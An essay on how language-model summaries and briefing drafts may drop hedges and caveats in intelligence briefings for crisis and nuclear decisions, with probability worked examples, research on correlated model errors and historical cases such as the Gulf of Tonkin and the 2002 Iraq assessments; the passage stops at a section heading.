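# Language-model summaries and briefing drafts as an influence on crisis decisions

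## How briefings reach senior officials, and where language models enter

Presidents, defence ministers and commanders seldom read the raw reports behind a decision to use force. They read short summaries prepared by their staff, or listen to someone who has read the material. Since about 2023, US defence and intelligence organisations have begun using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for some of this summarising and drafting. These models can reduce a hundred pages to one in seconds. They can also add a claim that the pages do not support, omit an important doubt, or present a guess as fact, and in a crisis the reader may be deciding whether to fire on another state.

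A generated summary is a language model's shorter version of one or more source texts. A briefing draft is text for a senior official that a model has written, wholly or partly, and that a person, the reviewer, should edit before it goes further. The principal is the official who receives the briefing and makes the decision, a term already used in Washington for the most senior office-holders.

### From raw report to principal

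The best-documented briefing of this kind is probably the US President's Daily Brief. The official page *What is the PDB?* describes it as a daily summary of "high-level, all-source information and analysis", so it can draw on agents, intercepts, satellite images and public material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, coordinates and delivers it, and the CIA and other agencies contribute. In *First Callers*, a study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) reconstructed how one issue was made in about 1995 and judged that the basics of the process had stayed the same over the years.

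As a typical example, suppose that US intelligence records a phone call in which a foreign supply officer tells a colleague that two mobile missile launchers left the northern garrison on Tuesday night. The officer, who heard this from a driver, adds that the launchers may be going to the annual exercise, which began in the same week last year.

The call is first rewritten before any analyst sees it, when a person or program picks it out and translates it. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, software at the National Security Agency identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant few. Not all such software is a recent language model, but these models also translate, and the translation has to preserve the officer's "may".

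An analyst then reads the call alongside other material, and a model may condense and merge these sources. The CIA's Osiris tool writes annotated summaries of public material and answers analysts' questions about it. According to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were already using it. Merging can also cause a source to be counted twice. If a local news site has picked up the driver's story, a summary might cite two sources when both accounts come from the same driver.

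The next step is drafting. In Treverton's account, the staff of the Daily Brief met early in the morning to settle on likely items, then canvassed offices for contributions until late afternoon while the drafting went on. The launchers get a few paragraphs at most. Language models are starting to be used in this step too. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's writing standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment and the part a hurried reader is most likely to read. Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no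 person took part in writing it.

In 1995, the draft was ready by 8 p.m. for the CIA's head of analysis and its director to review, by secure fax at home if necessary, and editors kept changing it through the night. William Webster, who directed the CIA under George H. W. Bush, recalled reading the night draft before bed, knowing it would change until four in the morning, then catching up with the edits in the car on the way to the president. Even without a language model, the most senior reviewer was still catching up with changes until shortly before the meeting. A model that edited the wording overnight would give such a reviewer more changes to check.

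Faster drafting does not by itself speed up review and approval. As The Cipher Brief points out, an analyst may now receive machine-generated findings in seconds and still wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. The same reviewers therefore receive more text. Analysts may also be poorly prepared to use these findings, because most get little training in what AI outputs represent, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for analysts.

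Between about 6 and 9 a.m. the briefers took the finished document to its readers and answered questions. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, said that he and his superior, Brent Scowcroft, used to grill the briefers before they saw the president, asking whether they had any evidence for a claim. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the briefer knowing the evidence behind the text. A briefer who has prepared from a generated summary cannot say that the launcher story came from a driver unless the summary included that detail.

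How much a principal trusts a sentence depends on what kind of claim it appears to make. Scowcroft, in an interview that Treverton quotes, sorted intelligence into facts, facts with an interpretation, and predictions. Leaders accept facts "pretty much wholesale", trust interpreted facts a little less, and often treat predictions as one opinion among others. In the invented item, "two launchers left" reads as a fact, although it is hearsay. "They are going to the exercise" is an interpretation. If a rewrite makes an interpretation look like a fact, leaders will trust it more without any new evidence.

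Some senior officials may bypass half of this chain. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical commander or ambassador who questions an AI system about a threat in the half-hour before a meeting, and says that elements of this already exist. Unless such a system has a built-in check, the official acts on a generated summary that no reviewer or briefer has seen.

### How a language model writes a summary

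To get a summary, a user gives the model the documents and an instruction, such as to condense them to 150 words. The program converts this text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given the sequence so far, adds one of the more probable ones to the end, and repeats these steps until the summary is complete. Developers first train models to predict the next word, and *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* notes that most national security uses go well beyond that task. Further training then makes the models better at following instructions and keeping to the documents provided.

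The supplied documents strongly affect which words the model is likely to produce next. After "two launchers left the northern garrison for", the transcript of the call makes "the annual exercise" a likely continuation. But the training text also affects the probabilities, and it includes many accounts of launchers leaving garrisons for firing positions, so the model can produce that ending instead. The basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the transcript. Some systems add a check, by attaching citations or running a second model over the draft. The prose will be fluent whether or not that check works, so fluency is not evidence that the source supports a sentence.

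Choosing what to include is a separate difficulty. Reducing forty pages to one means cutting nearly everything, and what can be cut depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out. The staff of the Daily Brief learned this each morning by asking the returning briefers how the principals had reacted, but a model has this information only if someone supplies it.

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a summary says only what its sources support. A perfectly faithful summary of the call is still false if the driver was wrong. The launcher item best illustrates the other basic terms.

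| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content in a model's output that its sources do not support | "The launchers are carrying nuclear warheads", when nobody on the call mentioned warheads. |
| Omission | Material in the source that the reader needed and the summary left out | The summary reports the departure and leaves out that an exercise began in the same week last year. |
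| Hedge | A word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim | "The launchers *may* be going to the annual exercise." |
| Caveat | A statement that limits a claim, such as a doubt about the source, a condition or a dissent | "The officer heard this from a driver and did not see the launchers leave." |
| Expressed certainty | How sure a text sounds, whether or not its claim is true | "The launchers have left" sounds surer than "the launchers appear to have left". |
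| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right | If analysts call each of a hundred such movements 70 percent likely to be an exercise, about seventy should be exercises. |

A reviewer can find some of these faults much more easily than others. The invented warheads appear in the draft, so a suspicious reader can look for them in the transcript. Nothing in the draft shows that a caveat is missing, and every remaining sentence may be accurate, so only someone who goes back to the source will notice. Calibration is even harder to check, because nobody can judge it from a single briefing. Judging it takes many statements with known outcomes, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide them.

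### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires American intelligence analysts to state the likelihood of an event using a term from one of two sets of seven. Each term corresponds to a range of percentages.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
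| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Neighbouring bands can differ by one word. Cutting "very" from "very unlikely" moves a judgement from 5–20 percent to 20–45 percent, and a human or machine editor trimming for length may well remove the word as padding.

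The second scale measures confidence, which is how strong the analysts' grounds are, given their reasoning, the amount and quality of the source material, and their understanding of the subject. They usually rate it as high, moderate or low. For the launchers, an analyst might write, "The launchers are likely to be going to the annual exercise. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one second-hand remark." Analysts must keep the two scales in separate sentences because readers confuse them. As a result, a summary can delete the confidence sentence and the remaining one will still look complete.

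The likelihood and confidence scales are separate but connected. In a paper completed in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) compared two hypothetical forecasts of an invasion. It considered "probably" with moderate confidence plausible, but "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, presumably because near-certainty needs stronger grounds. It also harshly criticized how agencies assessed confidence in practice. The 2007 version of the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The 2015 revision separated the two scales but did not end the disagreement. When a language model merges two agencies' assessments and writes that both hold a view with moderate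 confidence, the agencies may have judged their confidence by different criteria.

ODNI also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and point out significant differences between agencies. All of this takes up space, so it is an obvious thing to condense. A model that compares drafts with the standards, as Ellis foresees, could check that a draft describes its source, but checking that the description is right requires the original call.

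### Which nuclear functions briefing text feeds

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes two terms that other writers often conflate. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications through which a state directs its nuclear forces. Shanahan lists five functions under NC2, and the US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists the same five under NC3, but the difference in label doesn't matter for tracing the path of a briefing.

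- Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and circulation of information about forces, possible targets and world events. Briefing text feeds this function most directly, and the launcher item belongs here.
- Planning is the development and modification of plans for using nuclear weapons. Assessments of an adversary's forces and intentions go into it, often long before a crisis.
- Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation on whether to use the weapons. Briefings reach the principal here.
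- Force direction carries out decisions that the president has already taken. Briefing text has little part in it.
- Force management deals with the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Staff may well summarise documents for this work too, but it lies some way from the decision to fire.

As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He worried more about generative AI used outside those systems and procedures, whose output could shape assessments that later inform nuclear decisions, sometimes without a label showing its source.

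### Minutes, hours and days

How much a written briefing matters depends heavily on the time available. A leader deciding whether to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, may have only minutes. The Department of Defense describes a warning process in four steps. First, satellites and radars detect an event. Second, staff correlate the sensor data with intelligence about potentially hostile activity. Third, they check the warning using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites, looking for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Finally, the commander of North America's aerospace defences judges whether the continent is under attack, and the assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in an emergency conference call.

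That is too little time to draft, edit and read a two-page paper. Generated text could still influence the decision through the intelligence that staff use in the correlation step, or through what the people on the call had read in the days before.

Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises, and the briefing process then goes through all its written stages. According to the handbook, the president would be briefed on how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve US objectives and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them. The president would also consider the recommendations of senior advisers and might consult allies. Much of that material would begin as long documents that staff shorten several times, and they may use a language model each time. A slow crisis also leaves time to check the draft against its sources.

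In a crisis that lasts hours, a page of text can still reach the principal, but new reports about the launchers may arrive faster than any reviewer can read them. Staff then have a strong reason to use a generated summary and little time to check it against the reports.

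## Why a summary can move a decision

When staff condense forty reports into a page, the principal gets their conclusions but loses most of the means of checking them. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), an influential study of organisational decision-making. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance*, quote the central passage, in which people draw conclusions from the material in front of them and pass on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself". In March and Simon's example, staff turn completed survey questionnaires into statistical tables. Everyone else sees only the tables, where a respondent who hesitated between two answers counts the same as one who was certain.

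The doubt disappears when an analyst or a model replaces what a source reported with an inference from it. In the launcher item, "the officer heard from a driver that two launchers left" becomes "two launchers have left". The analyst may have thought hard about the driver's reliability, but everyone who receives the item afterwards has only the shorter sentence. The analyst or model that condenses the material therefore determines how much doubt the principal sees.

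The principal cannot easily restore the doubt that a summary leaves out. According to March and Simon, the recipient can check whether a message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but must mostly trust the editing, relying on confidence in the source and some knowledge of its biases. A principal who has worked with the same briefer for two years may know that the briefer tends to be alarmist, and can allow for it.

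That kind of knowledge is harder to acquire about a model. Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people applying machine learning to trading, investment or risk. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but create a new one, because users cannot explain how a model reached its result. Most of these models made predictions rather than wrote prose, but generated summaries raise a similar problem. An official can ask the model why it left out the driver, but the answer is also generated text. How organisations handle such uncertainty is poorly documented. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of the research, found less evidence on institutions than on individual users.

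### The effect of one lost word

Suppose officials put the probability of an attack in the coming days at 5 percent. A report then arrives that the launcher crews are "possibly" fitting live warheads. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of an attack before the report by the report's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable such a report is if an attack is coming than if none is. Exercises and rumours also produce hedged reports, so this one merits a ratio of only 2. A confirmed observation would be much rarer without an attack, so a reader might give it a ratio of 20.

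| Wording that reaches the principal | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The crews are possibly fitting live warheads." | 1 to 19 | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| "The crews are fitting live warheads." | 1 to 19 | 20 | 20 to 19 | 51% |

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such crises, 50 end in an attack and 950 do not. If hedged reports appear in 40 percent of the crises that end in an attack and 20 percent of those that do not, there are 20 true warnings and 190 false ones, so about 10 percent are true. If flat statements of fact appear in 40 percent and 2 percent, there are 20 true warnings and 19 false ones, so about half are true.

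The evidence is the same in both rows of the table, and the summary omits only an adverb. In ODNI's prescribed terms, that changes the attack from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance". A principal who would raise the alert level of nuclear forces at a 25 percent probability of attack would therefore raise it only in the second case. The principal's reasoning can be sound in both cases, because 51 percent is the correct estimate given the summary's wording.

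The effect of the wording depends heavily on officials' starting estimate. If they had put the probability of an attack at 1 percent, the two wordings would raise it to about 2 and 17 percent, both below the threshold. Omitting a hedge is more likely to change the decision when officials are already worried.

A principal who knows that summaries sometimes lose hedges can try to correct for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, explain that rival estimates can be combined by averaging them, with more weight on the more plausible ones. If the principal thinks it equally likely that the original said "possibly" or stated a fact, the average is about 30 percent. If the principal believes that only 3 in 100 unhedged sentences have lost a hedge, it is about 50 percent. Both figures are far above 9.5 percent, which only someone who goes back to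 the original report can reach.

Dropping the word "possibly" also affects the decision whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far an estimate might shift with new information. "Possibly" at least suggests that another satellite pass could change the estimate, so a principal who doesn't see the word has less reason to ask for one.

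### Forty claims and one reviewer

A model has many chances to lose such a word in a briefing. If a draft contains forty claims and the model has an independent 3 percent chance of distorting each one, the chance that it distorts at least one is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70 percent.

A reviewer who catches 60 percent of distortions reduces the rate per claim from 3 to 1.2 percent. The chance that at least one distortion remains is then about 38 percent. To lower that chance to 5 percent, the reviewer would have to catch about 96 percent of distortions. These figures are illustrative too, and the 60 percent is an assumption that experiments on real reviewers can replace with a measured rate. Many distortions would be harmless, such as a wrong date for a minister's visit.

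The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer's chance of noticing one doesn't depend on noticing another. In practice, several claims often depend on one source. Suppose the forty claims come from eight sources, five from each, and the model either reads a source correctly or misreads it throughout. With the same 3 percent error rate, the chance of any distortion falls to about 22 percent. But a faulty draft now contains at least five wrong claims, and they may well support one another, in which case the draft would pass March and Simon's test of internal consistency.

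A second reviewer also adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same distortions. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of distortions independently, together they miss 16 percent, and the chance that a distortion remains falls from 38 to 17.5 percent. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, the chance stays at 38 percent.

Adding more checkers is an old idea in engineering. A theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon shows how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. The economist Sah (1991) doubted that the theorem was much use to organisations, because complete reliability would take infinitely many parts, at infinite cost, and because people also make mistakes when they communicate. The theorem also assumes that the parts fail independently, which is doubtful for language models.

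### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An agency that buys its second model from another supplier may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

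The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a narrower field. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about one question in seven the majority vote was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

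Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. As a result, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Similarly, a model checking a briefing draft could approve the removal of a caveat that it would also have cut.

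Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. If forecasters are about equally accurate, a standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

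The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. The human range also comes from earlier research, not the same 568 questions. Still, all three models on average overestimated how often the events would happen, and averaging their answers would not remove that bias.

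None of these experiments tested summaries, and two models that choose the same wrong answer in a law exam might still drop different caveats from an intelligence report. A useful test would take the cases where at least one model makes an error and measure how often both make the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this measure for exam questions. An agency could apply it to its own summarising tools and use the result instead of assuming that the tools' errors are independent.

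### Influence from outside the nuclear system

A government can keep language models out of NC3 and still let their text affect a nuclear decision. Shanahan describes how this could happen. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more conventional networks, sensors and intelligence systems feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. A staff officer might use a language model to analyse a conventional military problem, and the result might go into a broader assessment that planners later use to develop nuclear options. The principal may not know that a model contributed anything.

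Shanahan adds that a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation, and that small errors could grow as they pass between connected systems. He also expects time pressure and stress to worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An unlabelled summary raises a slightly different problem, because a principal who does not know that a machine wrote it will probably trust it as much as anything else from the same staff. Shanahan therefore wants agencies to disclose their use of generative AI in intelligence assessments.

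Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, also argues that systems adjacent to NC3 can influence nuclear outcomes indirectly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, lists training, war gaming and intelligence-related work as areas where language models might be used, and describes the risks there as poorly understood. These are expert judgements about a plausible way for these systems to influence decisions, and Shanahan does not cite a case in which a generated text has changed a nuclear decision.

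### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that staff summaries lost caveats long before computers, sometimes with serious consequences. Shanahan partly agrees, accepting that some of the incremental effects may not differ much from those before AI. He is also just as wary of people who dismiss a machine's contribution in favour of gut instinct. If a model drops hedges no more often than a tired officer does, a single generated summary is no more dangerous than a human one.

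This is a good answer for one summary, but not for several offices summarizing the same report. Suppose that three offices each lose the word "possibly" 3 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three lose it about once in 37,000 reports. When only one or two lose it, somebody may notice that the versions differ. If all three use a model that makes the same errors each time, they all lose it about once in 33 reports. Each office is as accurate as before, but their summaries no longer differ in ways that might expose the error.

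A stronger reply is that principals hear from several independent sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how valuable that independence can be with an example in which two analysts both begin with a 5 percent probability of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If a principal chose a figure between the two, it would be too low, because each analyst would go higher after seeing the other's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent.

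Agreement between advisers adds much less when they share the same evidence. In the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30 or 40 percent up to 95 percent. "We are all looking at the same things", one senior CIA official said later. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend taking a weighted average of the estimates in such cases.

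The reply fails if all the sources pass through similar models and the principal still counts them as independent. Suppose two agencies' models both turn the hedged warhead report into a statement of fact. A principal who treats the two briefings as separate confirmations multiplies the odds by 20 twice and arrives at a probability of about 95 percent, although both briefings rest on the same report, which supports only 9.5 percent.

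Some sources would remain independent, such as an allied ambassador or an analyst who has read the original transcript. Saltini recommends redundant systems alongside AI, so that one failure does not disable the whole system. For briefings, a second system helps only if it does not make the same errors as the first.

There is also some evidence that people do not simply adopt the models' errors. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards the true outcome, and Spiro found no significant influence from the models after allowing for this. This is only weakly reassuring, because the test had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the second reading of each forecast came only about two months after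 the launch. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models as a group, so they had little reason to defer to them.

The strongest reply is that good summaries reduce overload. Suppose 200 reports arrive in an hour and staff can read only 50 of them, picked at random. A single decisive report then has a 75 percent chance of going unread. A model that condenses all 200 and keeps the decisive item 90 percent of the time reduces the chance of missing it to 10 percent. This gain remains even if every office uses the same model, although eight offices that each read their own random quarter of the reports would also have only about a 10 percent chance of all missing it.

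Condensing can also make advice clearer. Obama complained that the Abbottabad discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser think the analysts should have combined their estimates before presenting them, instead of leaving that to the president. On this view, uncertainty absorption can be useful if whoever does it weighs the evidence well.

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that AI might offset human bias or give leaders more time to decide, while others feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions. Participants were less concerned about output that people can validate without time pressure, but people may not have that time in a fast-moving crisis.

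## Caveats lost in briefings written by people

Three cases show how staff lost caveats when writing without a language model. Military action followed each case, and investigators later had enough of the underlying intelligence to compare it with what leaders, legislators or the public read.

### Two comrades or two ships

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001) that the second attack never happened. The North Vietnamese navy spent that night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

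The destroyers were expecting trouble because of a warning from a Marine listening post at Phu Bai. The post had intercepted part of a message telling some boats to get ready for "military operations". The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a long voyage, but the post reported an operation planned against the American patrol. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling a damaged boat. They gave their version a lower priority, and it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the warning was an interpretation.

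Within an hour of the supposed battle, Herrick reported that it left "many doubts". Pilots overhead had seen no enemy boats. Officials in Washington wanted proof of the battle, and that afternoon NSA issued a translated intercept that seemed to provide it. In the version from the Philippines, the North Vietnamese had shot at two aircraft, damaged at least one and "sacrificed two comrades", whereas in NSA's version they had shot down two aircraft and "sacrificed two ships".

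NSA had also merged two separate messages into one. The time on the intercept should have raised suspicion, because the North Vietnamese had the message ready to send barely an hour after the firing began, while the supposed battle was still going on. Hanyok thinks the two comrades were probably casualties of the real attack on 2 August.

The NSA team, perhaps fewer than ten people, worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school. The team was unsure whether the message referred to that night's events. It decided that it did, in what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", because the intercept's time matched that of the reported attack. The translation gave readers no sign of this doubt. Two days later, an NSA summary stated that North Vietnamese communications "demonstrate irrefutably" that their boats had fought a planned battle.

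Haste and fatigue may explain the translation, but not why the selection continued for months. A chronology that NSA completed in October used six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports and left out those describing the salvage work. Hanyok found no evidence that the administration had pressured the staff. He thinks the staff believed the attack had happened and explained away the evidence against it.

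NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputed part of this in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that anyone had skewed the intelligence, arguing that NSA had sent all its reports to its customers and had written the chronology only for internal use. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that when Phu Bai reported the suspect boats were under tow, NSA analysts had responded by speculating about other boats, for which they had no intercepts.

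The mistranslation's effect is hard to judge. President Johnson had approved air strikes by about 2 p.m. in Washington, half an hour before NSA issued the translation, so it cannot have prompted that first approval. But it arrived while officials were weighing Herrick's doubts, and it supplied two of the five pieces of evidence that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs relied on when they concluded, before the aircraft took off, that the attack had been real. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes without the intercepts. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

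Johnson may have known about the doubtful word. In his memoirs, he recalled experts explaining that the phrase meant either two boats or two men. If they told him this before the strikes, he went ahead despite having heard in conversation the caveat that was missing from the translation.

### "We judge"

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. The estimate was secret, but three days later the director of central intelligence published a white paper with almost the same key judgements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two documents. In the excerpts below, BW and CW stand for biological and chemical weapons.

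| Classified estimate | White paper | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The sign that this was a judgement |
| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", it is probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" | The thin evidence and the wide range |
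| The Department of Energy thinks Iraq's aluminium tubes are probably not for its nuclear programme | "Some believe" the tubes are probably for conventional weapons | The fact that the dissenters were the government's nuclear experts |
| A drone is probably meant to deliver biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | "Most analysts" think the drone is probably meant for this | The dissent of the agency that knew most about drones |

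The drafters also added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the white paper's sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents. The classified estimate discussed such an attack elsewhere, mainly as something Iraq might try if the regime's survival were at stake.

The phrase "we judge" was cut because the official in charge of the white paper had advised its drafter to avoid "we". He didn't yet know whether the paper would name the intelligence agencies as its author, so readers might not know who "we" were. He told the committee that this was purely a matter of style, and that the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was an assessment. A white paper from 1998 shows that he could have avoided the pronoun without losing the doubt, since it used "we" only once and kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials left out the names of the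 dissenting agencies for security reasons, because they feared that Iraq would learn which innocent explanation for the tubes American experts found believable.

The key judgements in the secret estimate already left out caveats, so restoring "we judge" to the white paper would not have solved the whole problem. They stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", while the caveats were in the longer text behind them. Many readers never reach that text, as a State Department analyst told the committee.

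At an earlier stage, analysts had built conclusions on other conclusions without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the committee called "layering". The presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this, analysts inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Largely from that inference, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and stockpiled as much as 500 tons. This is uncertainty absorption repeated at each step. If, for example, each of three such inferences has a 70 percent chance of being right when the one before it is right, and the conclusion has no other support, its probability is only about 34 percent.

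The deadline weakened the estimate somewhat. Staff completed it in about three weeks, when most estimates take three to six months, and skipped the usual review by outside experts. One CIA analyst regretted that a line about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa had no caveat, and thought the pace had contributed to the omission. But many of the analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee decided that haste had caused none of the fundamental flaws. It also found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. It mainly blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and managers who did not challenge that presumption.

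Many crises don't allow three weeks to prepare an estimate. During the Suez crisis of 1956, after the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France, American officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about 30 minutes, and the agency heads discussed and cleared it within a few hours.

The committee could not establish how the lost doubts affected President Bush, because the White House refused to hand over the relevant daily briefs. Senators, however, had asked for the estimate to inform their debate on authorising force, so it bore directly on that decision. One member of Congress said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorised the war "if we knew what we know now", according to PBS (2004). But by then investigators had searched Iraq without finding the weapons, whereas in 2002 Congress could have learned from a caveat only that the evidence was weak.

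### The British dossier

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. The dossier drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees intelligence judgements for ministers. A Committee of Privy Counsellors led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the dossier in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004).

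The JIC had admitted to "an unclear picture of the current status of Iraq's nuclear programme". The dossier left this out and stated that Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons", as Salon (2004) pointed out. Its best-known claim was that Iraq could use some weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes of an order. The Acronym Institute notes that the original claim referred only to chemical and biological weapons for the battlefield, not to longer-range ones. Adding "possibly" would not have helped much, because readers needed to know the kind of weapon to see that a short-range shell was no threat to another country's cities.

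These doubts appeared in the JIC's secret assessments but not in the public text, although the JIC knew the limits of its own assessments. Butler called the absence of the JIC's warnings a "serious weakness". In a passage that PBS quotes, the inquiry found that the wording may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had. The assessments were also based on weak evidence. Britain's foreign intelligence service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the Iraqi programmes, so most of its reports were inferential, according to a passage from Butler in the later Iraq Inquiry's report.

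Shortening explains little here, and pressure is harder to rule out than in the American case. Butler found no deliberate attempt by the government to mislead, as BASIC (2018) records. But Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, thought that the JIC's chairman might have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions on wording from the prime minister's press staff, according to an article from the British Academy. An inquiry is much less likely to prove an influence that the drafter did not notice than an order to exaggerate.

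Butler criticised the impression that the dossier gave, but this does not establish that ministers or Parliament would have decided differently with the caveats restored. His inquiry did change later briefings. According to evidence in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, every JIC assessment since Butler has carried a box on its front page, next to the key judgements, on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

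### The same words, different odds

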